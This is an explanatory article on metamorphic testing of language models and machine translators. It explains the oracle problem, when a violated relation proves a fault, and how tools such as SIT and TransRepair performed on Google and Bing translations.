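# Metamorphic testing of language models: how it finds errors and when it misreads them

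## Testing a language system without knowing the right answer

Metamorphic testing is a way to test software when nobody can say what the correct output is for most inputs. The tester runs the program on one input, changes that input in a controlled way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as they should be. Computer scientists proposed the method in 1998 for ordinary programs, such as those that search lists or compute functions. Researchers applied it to language much later. In *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) searched the literature and found no suitable papers from before 2018, but 44 from then until mid-2024, covering translation, question answering, sentiment analysis and 21 other tasks. The method suits language because text to test on is almost free, but a person has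 to spend time working out the correct answers for it.

### The oracle problem

A test oracle is any means of deciding whether an output is right. A pocket calculator can serve as the oracle for a program that squares numbers. Often there is no oracle, or using it is impractical, and testers call this the oracle problem. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, trace the term "test oracle" to 1978 and quote Elaine Weyuker's description of programs "written in order to determine the answer in the first place", whose correct output isn't known beforehand.

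When a program finds the shortest route between two points in a network, it is easy to check that the route exists. Checking that no shorter one exists may mean listing every route, and the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of points. Translation is harder to check in one respect, because the shortest route has one definite length, but a sentence usually has many good translations and nobody has a list of them.

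In *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) were concerned that testers learnt nothing further from tests that passed. They proposed assuming that the program still has a bug, even though its output looks correct, and using the passed test to build the next one. One of their examples is a binary search, which finds a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the list. Their version has a bug that makes it skip an element when it moves to the upper half. A search for 25 in the list 4, 6, 10, 15, 18, 25, 40 correctly returns position 6, but searches for its neighbours, 18 and 40, both fail.

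In their route example, unlike that one, nobody knows what the new search should return. The new test runs the same search backwards, from the destination to the start. In a network without one-way links, the shortest distance must be the same in both directions. If the two distances differ, the program is wrong, and the tester can tell without knowing the true distance. Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018), in *Metamorphic Testing*, a review that shares its main title with the 1998 report, recall that the method began as a way to generate tests and that its value against the oracle problem became clear later.

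The usual example is the sine function. *Metamorphic Testing and Beyond* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2004) works through it in degrees, using the rule that sin(180 − x) = sin x for every x. A program returns 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees, and a tester without a table of sines cannot easily tell whether that is right. So the tester also runs the program on 180 − 57.3 = 122.7 degrees and gets 0.8402. The two outputs should be equal, and the gap is much too big to come from rounding to four decimals, so the program must contain an error.

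Simple rules of this sort can find many faults. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues describes how Le and others tested compilers, which turn source code into programs that a machine can run. Their rule was that deleting statements that never run on a given input should not change how the compiled program behaves on that input. Using this rule, they found more than 100 faults in GCC and LLVM, two popular compilers.

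### What a metamorphic relation is

A metamorphic relation is a rule saying that if two or more inputs stand in a stated relation, their outputs must stand in a stated relation too. Cho and colleagues write it as an implication:

Rᵢ(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2

Here Rᵢ is the input relation and Rₒ the output relation. In the 2018 review, f stands for what the program ought to compute, and the tester checks the rule by putting the program's actual outputs in place of f's. For the sine rule, Rᵢ is "x₂ = π − x₁" and Rₒ is "f(x₁) = f(x₂)". (The demand for at least two inputs rules out facts like −1 ≤ sin x ≤ 1, which a tester can check on a single run.)

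Chen and colleagues require a metamorphic relation to be a necessary property of f, meaning that it follows logically from what f is. *Datamorphic Testing* (2019) states the same requirement in terms of the program: if the program is correct on the inputs, the relation holds. If the relation does not hold, then the program is incorrect on at least one of those inputs. This conclusion is only as reliable as the original implication, which for rules about language is often only likely to be true.

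The tester starts with a source input and changes it, for example by replacing a word, to make a follow-up input. This change is called the input transformation. An input to a large language model usually has two parts, an instruction ("translate this") and a text. Cho and colleagues change only the text so that the outputs stay comparable.

Most rules for language have one of two output relations, equivalence or difference. Equivalence is the most common in the catalogue of 191 rules that Cho and colleagues compiled. For example, natural language inference is the task of deciding whether a hypothesis follows from a premise (entailment), conflicts with it (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). If the tester paraphrases the premise, the label should stay the same. Difference is the next most common relation. *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* (2024) gives an example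 in its overview of earlier methods, the rule that sentences with different meanings should not have the same translation. Under this rule, "The bank approved the loan" and "The bank refused the loan" should have different German translations. Other output relations are also possible. For instance, if the tester removes one of several alternative conditions from a database search, the search should return a subset of the earlier results.

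Tests of language systems often use two more specific expectations. Structure invariance is the expectation that sentences differing in one word get outputs with similar grammatical structure. For example, the translations of "She bought a lamp" and "She bought a chair" should have the same subject-verb-object structure. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* (2019) turns this expectation into a testing method. Token-perturbation consistency is the expectation that changing one or a few tokens (the words or pieces of words that a language model processes) leaves the rest of the output, or the whole answer, unchanged. If "Tom has three cats" becomes "Tom has four cats", only the number in the translation should change. Translating the new sentence as "Tom has four dogs" would preserve the grammatical structure but break token-perturbation consistency.

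### When a violation proves a fault

In practice a program decides whether the output relation holds, using an output comparison such as an exact string match or a similarity score with a threshold. A violation is a test in which the output comparison reports that the output relation does not hold. A fault is an output that is wrong for its input, whether or not any test reveals it.

A test can report a violation when there is no fault, which is a false alarm (many papers say "false positive"). It can also report no violation when an output is wrong, which is a missed fault. Barr and colleagues formalize this by comparing an oracle with an imaginary one that is always right. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, so it misses no faults, and complete if it accepts everything correct, so it raises no false alarms. They write that, in general, an oracle cannot be both sound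 and complete.

So when does a violation prove a fault? Write G(x) for the set of acceptable outputs for an input x. Let x be the source input and x′ the follow-up input, and let y and y′ be the outputs that the system actually gives. Then y is a fault exactly when it lies outside G(x), and likewise for y′ and G(x′). The inference from violation to fault needs three things:

1. *Faithful transformation.* The transformation did what the rule says, so x and x′ really satisfy the input relation.
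2. *Compatible answers.* Every pair of acceptable outputs, one from G(x) and one from G(x′), satisfies the output relation.
3. *Accurate comparison.* When the output comparison reports that the output relation fails for y and y′, it does fail.

Suppose the output comparison reports a violation. Since the comparison is accurate, y and y′ do not satisfy the output relation. The transformation was faithful, so the rule applies to this pair of inputs. If both outputs were acceptable, they would be compatible and would therefore satisfy the relation. So at least one of them lies outside its acceptable set.

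Compatibility holds automatically for the sine function, because G(x) contains a single number and trigonometry guarantees that the numbers for x and π − x are equal. The traditional definition doesn't need to mention G, because f has one value per input. Language systems usually have more than one acceptable output per input, so the same argument doesn't apply to them.

Suppose the rule is that paraphrasing a question should not change the answer, and that the paraphrase is perfect, so G(x′) = G(x). Suppose also that this set contains two different answers, a and b, and that the system answers a to the source input and b to the follow-up input. Both answers are right, but a comparison that checks for identical answers raises a false alarm, even though nothing malfunctioned. Cho and colleagues found this problem in relation extraction, the task of naming how two things in a text relate to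 each other. For Charles I and Charles II, "son" and "successor" are both good answers.

A looser notion of "the same" partly solves this problem. Under any mathematical equivalence, two answers that match a third also match each other. So if every acceptable answer to the source input matches every acceptable answer to the follow-up input, the acceptable answers to the source input must also match one another. A tester can achieve this for answers that differ only in wording by counting outputs as the same when they have the same meaning. But "son" and "successor" have different meanings, and an output relation loose enough to accept that pair would presumably accept some wrong answers too. Accurate comparison also becomes harder because a program has to judge whether two outputs mean the same thing. Cho and colleagues used a similarity score for this and found that it sometimes failed to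 match "unknown" with another reply to the same effect.

The 1998 report includes a simple example of the problem. Two routes can tie for shortest, so the backwards search may return a different route even when the program has no bug. Chen and colleagues note this and compare distances instead, since every correct route has the same length. Barr and colleagues observe that equality is usually not enough for systems whose output varies from run to run, and they point to relations such as overlap between sets of outputs, or statistical tests. Translation has no obvious equivalent of route length, a simple quantity that all good translations share and bad ones tend to get wrong.

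Compatibility can also fail when each input has just one natural answer. Changing one word in "I love Paris" gives "I miss Paris". The ordinary French translations are "J'aime Paris" and "Paris me manque", where Paris becomes the subject. Both are correct, but structure invariance does not hold. *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* claims only that similar sentences "often" have translations of similar structure, which is accurate but too weak to support a proof. For a difference relation, compatibility means that no output is acceptable for both inputs. "He is tired" and "She is tired" differ in meaning, but Finnish uses the same pronoun for "he" and "she", so "Hän on väsynyt" is the right translation of both.

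The tests are still useful when one of the three conditions may fail, but a violation is then only evidence of a fault, not proof. The strength of that evidence can be measured. In the sample that Cho and colleagues checked by hand, about 62% of violations were real faults.

### Rules that a program can carry out exactly

Faithful transformation sounds like a formality, and for mathematical software it nearly is. Cho and colleagues use the rule x² = (−x)² to make the point. To get the follow-up input, a program flips the sign of x. To compare the outputs, it checks whether two numbers are equal. There is no gap between the rule as a person states it and the rule as the program carries it out, so if a false alarm did turn up, the rule itself would have to be wrong. (The sine rule is very slightly messier. A computer cannot store π exactly, so the tester has to allow for a little rounding.)

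The instruction "Paraphrase the sentence" describes the result the tester wants but gives no procedure for reaching it. Cho and colleagues used Hermes 2, an openly available language model, to write the paraphrases, giving it a short prompt and a few examples. They did preliminary checks of its output but did not validate it formally. This seems reasonable, but it means they used one fallible language system to write tests for another.

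Such a test can wrongly report a violation when the paraphrase changes the right label. Suppose the premise is "A man is playing a guitar" and the hypothesis is "The man is performing". The right label is neutral, as he could be practising at home. If the paraphrase of the premise reads "A man is performing on a guitar", the hypothesis follows and the right label becomes entailment. A system that answers "neutral" and then "entailment" is right both times, but the test counts the change as a violation.

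Cruder transformations can also change the input too much. One of the rules that Cho and colleagues ran introduces a spelling mistake, which should not change the answer. In one case "What is the capital of Chile?" became "What is the apitpul of Chile?", and a wrong answer to that is hard to count as a fault in the system. With difference relations, the transformation may instead change too little, so that the old answer is still correct. Transformations that changed too much or too little were the most common source of false alarms in their study.

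### Which output is wrong, and what a pass leaves open

If all three conditions hold, a violation proves that at least one output is wrong, but not which one. In the sine example, a table gives 0.8415 for 57.3 degrees, which shows that the program went wrong on the follow-up input. But the test was meant for a tester who has no table, and without one the tester couldn't rule out that both outputs were wrong.

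When a language system gives inconsistent answers to a pair of inputs, a person has to read both to tell which answer is wrong. Cho and colleagues show a case in which an old version of OpenAI's GPT-4 labelled a premise and hypothesis neutral, then labelled a paraphrased version entailment. They judged the first answer correct because nothing in the premise showed that the man in it was performing. In another case, the first answer could easily be the wrong one. The tool in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation* therefore reports the original sentence and its translation alongside the altered ones.

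The other limit is that a system can pass every test and still be useless. A natural language inference classifier that answers "neutral" to everything satisfies every equivalence relation, because its answer never changes when the input is paraphrased or misspelled. Similarly, a program that always returns 0 satisfies the sine rule, sin(π − x) = sin x, at every x.

A difference relation would catch the stuck classifier. If the tester negates the hypothesis and expects the label to change, a classifier that always answers "neutral" fails every time. But a perfect classifier also fails on the guitar player example, because the premise doesn't settle whether he is performing, so "neutral" is the correct label for both the hypothesis and its negation. To avoid such false alarms, the tester would have to restrict the relation to inputs whose correct label is not neutral, which requires some knowledge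 of the right answers.

Less contrived faulty programs can also pass metamorphic tests. In their 2004 paper, Chen and colleagues describe a faulty sine program that gave correct results for the first five angles they tried, all between 0 and π/2 with well-known sines. They then applied ten metamorphic relations to each angle. One relation exposed the fault at all five angles, sin(π − x) = sin x exposed it at two, and two relations never exposed it. One of those two was sin²x + sin²(π/2 − x) = 1, which would have exposed the program that always returns 0. Whether the same fault shows up therefore depends on both the relation and the input, and a tester who had used only the two relations that never exposed it would have seen every test pass.

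Using several relations that differ from one another can catch more errors. The 2018 review by Chen and colleagues cites an experiment on six conventional programs in which three to six diverse relations, on average, revealed at least 90% of the faults that a real oracle could detect. The share is probably lower for language models, because their mistakes can be very consistent. A model that answers a question wrongly will often give the same wrong answer to a paraphrase, and the test then passes under any equivalence relation. In about 27% of the tests that Cho and colleagues ran, the relation held even though the answer to the source input was wrong.

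## Structure-invariant testing of Google Translate and Bing

Sun and Zhou (2018), in *Metamorphic testing for machine translations*, tested English-to-Chinese translation in Google Translate and Microsoft Translator without a human judge or reference translation. They had noticed that BLEU, a common score for how much a translation overlaps with a human one, is unreliable on short sentences, which are now the norm online. Their technique, MT4MT, takes a simple sentence such as "Tom likes Nike", replaces the person or the brand, and reports a violation if the translation changes by more than one token. This is token-perturbation consistency, which is a reasonable expectation for a three-word sentence.

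Few newspaper sentences look like "Tom likes Nike". Pinjia He, Clara Meister and Zhendong Su of ETH Zurich wanted a test for ordinary sentences. They described one, structure-invariant testing (SIT), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, a 2019 preprint that they presented at a software engineering conference in 2020. Like MT4MT, SIT replaces one word in a sentence, but it only requires the structure of the translation to stay the same, which is a weaker condition than MT4MT's.

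### How SIT makes its test sentences

SIT hides each noun and adjective in a sentence, one at a time, and uses BERT, a Google language model trained to fill gaps in text, to list the most likely words for the gap. It keeps only the words with the same part of speech as the hidden one. Each of these gives a follow-up input that differs from the source input by one word. In "I live on campus with smart people", for example, SIT can replace "smart" with "cute" or "tall".

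He, Meister and Su replaced only nouns and adjectives, to keep the method simple and avoid ungrammatical sentences. They chose BERT over the simpler option of looking up words that tend to be used in similar ways, because such a lookup ignores the rest of the sentence. It might rate "fork" and "plate" as similar, even though "plate" can't replace "fork" in "a fork in the road". BERT takes the whole sentence into account, so its suggestions usually fit. They don't have to be synonyms, so "tall" can replace "smart", because the rule is only about the structure of the translation.

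The system under test then translates the source sentence and all its variants. The experiment averaged 2,012 sentences for every 100 originals, or about 20 each. Testing Google Translate on 100 originals took about 25 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for translations.

### From translations to a distance

SIT uses a parser to work out the structures of the sentences it compares. It can use either of two kinds, both of which produce a tree. A constituency parser groups words into phrases, and phrases into larger phrases. In "The tall man sleeps", it groups "the tall man" as a noun phrase and "sleeps" as a verb phrase, and joins the two into a sentence. The words are at the ends of the tree's branches, with the phrases above them. A dependency parser links individual words and labels the links. In the same sentence, it labels "man" as the subject of "sleeps" and "tall" as an adjective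 that modifies "man". The words themselves are the tree's branching points, and the root is the one word that doesn't modify any other, here "sleeps". SIT parses only the translations, which in the experiment were in Chinese.

He, Meister and Su also tried comparing the translations as plain strings, by counting the single-character edits needed to turn one into the other. But "On Friday, we went to the movies" and "We went to the movies on Friday" are many edits apart, although either would be an acceptable translation. Parsing should remove this difference, because both sentences have the same phrases and links between words. Quanjun Zhang and colleagues note in *Machine Translation Testing via Syntactic Tree Pruning* that dependency trees do not prescribe a word order.

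Having built a tree, SIT uses rather little of it. It counts how many relations of each type the translation contains (or phrases of each type, with a constituency parser) and adds up the differences between the two translations:

d(y, y′) = Σᵣ |cᵣ(y) − cᵣ(y′)|

Here cᵣ(y) is the number of relations of type r in the translation y. The vertical bars make a surplus and a shortage both add to the distance instead of cancelling out.

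The campus sentence is He, Meister and Su's own example. Google translated the "smart" and "cute" versions correctly and with the same structure, but its Chinese for the "tall" version means "I live on campus, I am tall." The table shows how SIT could compute the distances, using counts invented for illustration.

| Type of relation (invented counts) | "smart" | "cute" | "tall" |
|---|---|---|---|
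| Subject | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Adjective modifying a noun | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Particle linking an adjective to its noun | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Prepositional phrase | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Clause joined to another clause | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Distance from "smart"** | – | 0 | 5 |

"Smart" and "tall" differ by one in every row, so their distance is 5. SIT reports a variant when its distance from the original exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 4, it would report "tall" and pass "cute". If several variants of one sentence exceed the threshold, SIT ranks them by distance and shows the top k, where the tester chooses k. It groups these with the original sentence and its translation into what He, Meister and Su call an issue, so each original sentence gives at most one issue.

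SIT doesn't adjust the distance for sentence length. A dependency tree has at most one relation per word, so two translations of seven words each can't be more than 14 apart, even if they share no relation types. A high threshold therefore excludes short sentences, however badly the system translates them.

### What SIT found in 2019

He, Meister and Su took 200 sentences from CNN articles, half about politics and half about business. The sentences averaged about 19 words, and none had more than 35, to show that translators fail on fairly short sentences too. They ran SIT on the English-to-Chinese translations of Google Translate and Bing Microsoft Translator, then inspected every issue by hand and called it buggy if they agreed that it contained a translation error.

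With the dependency parser, SIT reported 92 issues for Google and 100 for Bing, each about half the number of original sentences. Of these, 64 of the Google issues and 70 of the Bing issues were buggy. The share of buggy issues is called top-1 accuracy because it is based on only the original sentence and the highest-ranked variant in each issue.

| Output comparison | Google: top-1 accuracy (buggy issues) | Bing: top-1 accuracy (buggy issues) |
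|---|---|---|
| Character edits | 55.0% (55) | 58.8% (60) |
| Constituency parser | 61.3% (62) | 67.0% (67) |
| Dependency parser | 69.5% (64) | 70.0% (70) |

Parsing seems to help, since both parsers beat character edits on both systems. The dependency parser's lead over the constituency parser is less certain, especially on Bing, where it is three points on about 100 issues. When He, Meister and Su counted the three highest-ranked variants, the dependency version's accuracy rose to 73.9% for Google and 78% for Bing. Some of this rise is automatic, because each extra translation is another chance to find a mistake.

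(In the abstract of the conference version of *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, the 64 and 70 are "buggy translations" instead of "buggy issues". The preprint's wording is more accurate, because an issue contains at least two translations and more than one of them may be wrong.)

These results come from a low threshold of 4 for the dependency parser. On Bing, this gave an accuracy of about 70%. Raising the threshold to 15 increased accuracy to 86%, but SIT then reported fewer issues. He, Meister and Su recommend a low threshold for intensive testing before a release. A high threshold suits a tool that runs continuously on sentences from the web, where there is always more text to try. They seem to have chosen 4 using the same 200 sentences, so it may not be the best value for other texts or languages.

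They sorted the errors into five types. The counts below show how many sentences have each type when k is 1. A sentence can have more than one type.

| Type of error | Example, with the Chinese put back into English | Google | Bing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under-translation: something is missing | "lying to Congress" became "lying" | 35 | 17 |
| Over-translation: something is added or repeated | "a big step" became "one a big step" | 9 | 8 |
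| Incorrect modification: a word modifies the wrong thing | "a hub of new auto manufacturing" became "a new hub of auto manufacturing" | 4 | 2 |
| Word or phrase mistranslation | "share my point of view" became "agree with my point of view" | 44 | 54 |
| Unclear logic: right words, wrong connection | "serving the country in elected office" became "serving in elected office as a country" | 27 | 31 |

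He, Meister and Su also tried using the reported errors to repair a translator. They had no access to Google's or Bing's models, so they trained a small one themselves. Starting from 40 sentences, SIT found 105 that this model translated wrongly. They wrote correct translations and trained the model on them. It then translated all 105 correctly, which isn't very surprising, since it had been trained on those same sentences. Its BLEU score on other text rose by only 0.13, so there is little sign that its translation improved in general.

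### What the accuracy figure counts

An issue counts as buggy if any translation in it contains an error, including the translation of the original sentence. The error doesn't need to be related to the structural difference that made SIT report the issue. Suppose SIT reports two translations because one has "after 10 years" and the other "10 years from now", both of which are fine. If a person checking them notices that both have the wrong word for "unions", the issue counts as buggy and raises SIT's accuracy.

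Something like this probably happened in the experiment. Bing translated a sentence about car factories in the American South, and "the South" came out as "South Korea". In Chinese each of these is a single noun, so using one for the other should leave the grammatical structure as it was. Presumably something else in the sentence produced the distance, and the people checking it found South Korea when they read the whole translation. More generally, the wrong choice of a word is the most common type of error in the table, and it is also the type that a comparison of structures seems least suited to detect. (Some wrong words do change the structure. Google took "admit", in a sentence about universities admitting students, to mean "agree unwillingly that", which needs a whole clause after it.)

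More than half of the errors in the issues that SIT reported were in translations of the original sentences, so a person could have found them by reading those translations. He, Meister and Su counted 55 different errors in Google's translations of the originals, and 45 more that occurred only in the top-ranked variants. For Bing, they counted 60 and 32.

SIT could still be useful for deciding which translations to read, but testing this requires comparing the sentences it reported with the rest. SIT's 70% would be no better than picking sentences at random if 70% of all Bing's translations contained an error, but more than three times better if 20% did. He, Meister and Su do not give an error rate for the unreported sentences, so their results don't show whether SIT does better than random selection.

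### Later runs of SIT

Two other groups have since run SIT as a baseline for methods of their own, and their results help to fill this gap.

Zhang and colleagues used 1,200 English sentences in twelve sets of 100, again translated into Chinese. SIT's precision, which they defined as top-1 accuracy had been, was 58.0% on Google and 62.3% on Bing. Two of the twelve sets appear to be the original politics and business sentences, because SIT generated 2,084 and 1,941 sentences from them, and the average matches the 2,012 of the 2019 experiment. In these two sets, 79% of the issues SIT reported contained an error, compared with only 48% in the other ten.

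They also report how many of the wrongly translated originals each method found, as a number and as a percentage of the total, so the total can be calculated. In the two older sets, roughly 80% of the original sentences were translated wrongly, almost the same as SIT's precision there. On these figures, a person checking original sentences at random would have found an error about as often as a person reading SIT's reports, and would have had to read only one translation each time instead of two.

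On the ten newer sets, the calculation gives an error rate of around 70%, well above SIT's 48%. It would be odd for an error-finding tool to do worse than chance, so people may have applied a stricter standard to the reported issues than to the originals. The comparison is inexact in either case, but it doesn't support the idea that an accuracy of 70% is far above the background rate.

Xie, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Word Closure-Based Metamorphic Testing for Machine Translation*, give a clearer answer because they labelled every pair of translations, whether or not SIT reported it. They used SIT's word replacement to make one variant of each of 600 English news sentences, then removed unsuitable pairs by hand, leaving 175. On 28 February 2023 they collected Chinese translations from Google, Bing and Youdao, a Chinese service. Two people then judged whether each pair of translations was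 inconsistent, for instance because the same English words had received different meanings. Errors unrelated to an inconsistency didn't count, so this test is stricter than the one in 2019.

| System | Inconsistent pairs, of 175 | Pairs SIT reported | Reported pairs that were inconsistent | Inconsistent pairs that SIT found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 33 (19%) | 41 | 39.0% | 48.5% |
| Bing | 26 (15%) | 11 | 63.6% | 26.9% |
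| Youdao | 39 (22%) | 77 | 37.7% | 74.4% |

SIT does better than chance by this measure. A pair that it reported for Google was about twice as likely to be inconsistent as a pair picked at random. The factor was about 1.7 for Youdao and more than 4 for Bing, although the Bing figure is based on only 11 reported pairs. The factor was also about 2 for translations from Chinese into English. These figures somewhat overstate SIT's performance, because Xie and colleagues tried many thresholds and kept the one that gave SIT its best overall score on these same pairs.

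These results all describe older versions of Google's and Microsoft's translators, not the ones offered today. He, Meister and Su noticed that some of the errors they reported had already disappeared after they released their data in July 2019.

### Where the false alarms come from

He, Meister and Su name three sources of false alarms, which correspond to unfaithful transformations, inaccurate comparisons and incompatible answers. They don't say how many false alarms each source caused.

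BERT sometimes suggests a word that fits the grammar but makes no sense. For example, it turned "on the way" into "on the fact", and the Chinese for the new phrase naturally has a different structure. This may be a common problem, since Xie and colleagues could use only 175 pairs from the 600 sentences they started with, while a rival method of replacing words left them with 576. Their figures for SIT therefore describe a version in which a person checks the test sentences, and a fully automatic run would probably raise more false alarms.

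Parsers also make mistakes. If a parser analyses two similar Chinese sentences differently, SIT measures a distance between them that their structures don't have. Even with sensible sentences and a perfect parser, a translator may choose a different structure that is just as good, as with "10 years from now" and "after 10 years".

To limit false alarms, SIT ranks the variants by distance and shows the most distant first. This should keep small accidental differences low on the list. But it may move odd replacements to the top, because a sentence that makes no sense is quite likely to get a translation unlike all the others.

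SIT also raises false alarms because it adds up differences over a whole sentence. Several harmless differences in different places can together exceed the threshold, although none would look suspicious alone. Xie and colleagues attribute 12 of SIT's 25 false alarms on Google's Chinese translations to this.

### Errors that SIT misses

A translator can get a word wrong without changing the structure, for example by turning "four cats" into "four dogs". The counts are then identical, so the distance is 0. Of the 17 inconsistent pairs that SIT missed in Google's Chinese translations, Xie and colleagues attributed 9 to a change of meaning that left the structure the same.

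They attributed another 7 to real differences that were too small for SIT to report. In one example, SIT changed "treasury secretary" to "interior secretary" in a sentence about phones that turned out to be substandard. Google translated "taking down listing" as removing the phones from sale in one version and as deleting a list in the other. It also added "US" to one secretary's title. The distance between the two translations was only 2, so SIT reported nothing. Lowering the threshold would catch this pair but also flag more harmless differences.

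At any threshold, SIT misses errors in which a translator uses the right words but reverses the relations between them. "The lawyer questioned the witness" and "The witness questioned the lawyer" each have one subject and one object, so the distance between them is 0. The tree shows who questioned whom, but SIT loses that information when it reduces the tree to counts of relations. He, Meister and Su criticize Word Mover's Distance for finding no difference between "He went to the store" and "Store he the went to". Their own measure avoids that problem but has a similar one, because it ignores which words each relation connects.

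One of their examples comes close to this. Google correctly translated "they remain bastions of privilege", but when SIT replaced "bastions" with "prisoners", the Chinese came out as "prisoners' privilege", with "prisoners" modifying "privilege" instead of the reverse. Because one noun modifies the other either way, the reversal alone needn't change any count. SIT did report this sentence, so the counts differed somewhere, perhaps because the parser analysed the phrase differently.

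The remaining kind of error appears in the translation of every variant. Zhang and colleagues cite a film review with the sentence "A similarly affecting scene comes a little later in the movie." "Affecting" here means moving, but Google translated it with a word for influence. When SIT replaced "scene" with "moment", the translation kept its structure, so SIT reported no error. Google translated "affecting" correctly once Zhang and colleagues deleted "similarly", but SIT only replaces words.

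Xie and colleagues' figures do not include misses of this kind, because two translations with the same mistake are consistent with each other. Zhang and colleagues counted every original sentence with a wrong translation, so their figures include these misses. Across their 1,200 sentences, SIT found 12% of the originals that Google had mistranslated and 11% of those that Bing had.

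## Inconsistent translations and wrong translations: TransRepair

SIT compares only the structure of translations, so it misses errors like translating "four cats" as "four dogs". *Automatic Testing and Improvement of Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) describes TransRepair, a tool that compares the words. It replaces one word in a sentence and checks whether the translation of the rest stays the same. MT4MT did this for sentences like "Tom likes Nike", but TransRepair works on ordinary news sentences and tolerates small differences. Zeyu Sun, the first author, is not the Sun who worked on MT4MT. The group presented TransRepair in 2020, in the same conference session as SIT.

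The TransRepair paper opens with an example from Google Translate in July 2019. In the Chinese translation of "Men do good research in computer science", "good" became *hen hao de*, meaning "very good". Changing "men" to "women" turned "good" into *henduo*, meaning "a lot", so women did a lot of research instead of good research. "Male students" and "female students" produced the same difference.

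Sun and colleagues call a change like this an inconsistency and count it as a bug. One of the translations in this example is also wrong, but their results suggest that inconsistencies often occur without a wrong translation.

### Choosing the replacement words

TransRepair takes its replacement words from a list that Sun and colleagues prepared in advance. To build the list, they used word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers (a vector) that reflects the contexts in which the word appears. The similarity of two words is the cosine of the angle between their vectors:

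sim(w₁, w₂) = (v₁ · v₂) / (|v₁| |v₂|)

A value of 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. Sun and colleagues kept a pair of words if their similarity was above 0.9 in both the GloVe and spaCy embedding models, which gave them 131,933 pairs. The words in a pair don't have to be synonyms. "Boys" and "girls" appear in similar contexts, so replacing one with the other should not change the rest of the translation.

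He, Meister and Su avoided this kind of list in SIT because it ignores the rest of the sentence. To reduce the problem, TransRepair replaces only nouns, adjectives and numbers, then parses the sentence before and after the change. It discards the new sentence if the new word has a different part of speech from the old one. This is meant to catch cases such as "a good one" becoming "a good another".

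TransRepair produced 21,960 candidate variants from 2,001 English sentences of news commentary. The filter kept 4,692, which came from 1,323 of the original sentences, with at most five variants for each. Two of the researchers checked 400 variants by hand and judged 397 (99%) to be grammatical and suitable for the test. One of the other three changed "a kind spirit" to "a sort spirit". Another changed "two earthquakes with magnitude 4.4 and 4.5 respectively" to six earthquakes but still gave only two magnitudes.

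### The consistency score

Part of the translation ought to change, because the new word needs its own translation. TransRepair should ignore that part and compare the rest. But programs that match words across languages make mistakes, so there is no reliable way to find the new word in the Chinese. Sun and colleagues get round this by trying several deletions and keeping the most favourable result:

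1. A standard program called Wdiff finds the slices where the two translations differ.
2. TransRepair deletes one slice at a time from each translation to make shortened versions, and keeps the full translations too. It doesn't delete slices of more than five words, which are unlikely to be the translation of a single word.
3. It compares every version of one translation with every version of the other. The highest similarity is the consistency score.

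Sun and colleagues illustrate the deletions with "A B C D F" and "B B C G H F", where each letter stands for a word. The differing slices are "A" and "D" in the first and "B" and "G H" in the second. The table completes the example using one of their similarity measures, which divides the length of the longest common subsequence (the longest series of words that occurs in both versions in the same order, with gaps allowed) by the length of the longer version.

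| | B B C G H F (full) | B C G H F (without "B") | B B C F (without "G H") |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A B C D F** (full) | 3/6 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| **B C D F** (without "A") | 3/6 | 3/5 | 3/4 |
| **A B C F** (without "D") | 3/6 | 3/5 | 3/4 |

The longest common subsequence is "B C F" every time. The highest similarity is 3/4, so the consistency score is 0.75.

If "D" and "G H" are the translations of the replaced word, the bottom right cell shows the right comparison. It leaves one difference, "A" against "B", in the part that should have stayed the same. However, the deleted slices don't have to correspond to each other. Deleting "A" from one translation and "G H" from the other also gives 3/4.

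The two sentences about research also differ in two places: the words for "men" and "women", and the words for "good". Deleting one difference leaves the other. If each Chinese character counts as a word, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments, at most 13 of 15 characters match, for a score of about 0.87.

Keeping the highest similarity helps to prevent false alarms, but it also hides some errors. Two translations that differ in only one short slice get a perfect score of 1, whatever the difference is. For example, the German sentences "Tom hat drei Katzen" (three cats) and "Tom hat vier Hunde" (four dogs) differ in one slice of two words. Removing that slice leaves "Tom hat" in both, so TransRepair misses the error. In Chinese, a counting word between the number and the noun splits the difference into two slices, so TransRepair would report the error.

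### How often the translations were inconsistent

Sun and colleagues tested Google Translate and a model they trained themselves, which they call Transformer after its architecture. They tried four similarity measures: the longest common subsequence, the number of edits between the translations, BLEU, and a comparison of word frequencies that gives rare words more weight. Each measure needed a threshold below which TransRepair would report an inconsistency. To set the thresholds, they labelled 100 pairs of Google's translations as consistent or inconsistent, then chose the thresholds that best reproduced their labels. The threshold for the longest common subsequence was 0.963.

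To test the thresholds, they compared TransRepair's reports with their earlier labels for 298 other pairs per translator. They measured agreement with the F-measure, which combines precision (the share of reported pairs that people also called inconsistent) and recall (the share of inconsistent pairs that the tool reported). It averaged 0.82 for Google and 0.88 for Transformer. With the longest common subsequence, for example, TransRepair reported 113 of Google's pairs, of which people had called 91 inconsistent. It missed 16 other inconsistent pairs.

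These figures measure how well TransRepair finds inconsistencies, not wrong translations. The labellers called a pair inconsistent if, apart from the replaced word, the two translations differed in meaning, tone or the characters used for a proper name. A pair can therefore be inconsistent even when both translations are good, because they may differ only in tone.

Sun and colleagues checked pairs by hand and found inconsistencies in 36% of Google's and 47% of Transformer's. They then ran TransRepair on the 4,592 pairs they had not used to set the thresholds. It flagged 36% to 41% of pairs for Google and 40% to 46% for Transformer, depending on the similarity measure. Their headline figures of 36% and 40% are the lowest of these automatic counts, and the 40% for Transformer is clearly below the 47% found by hand.

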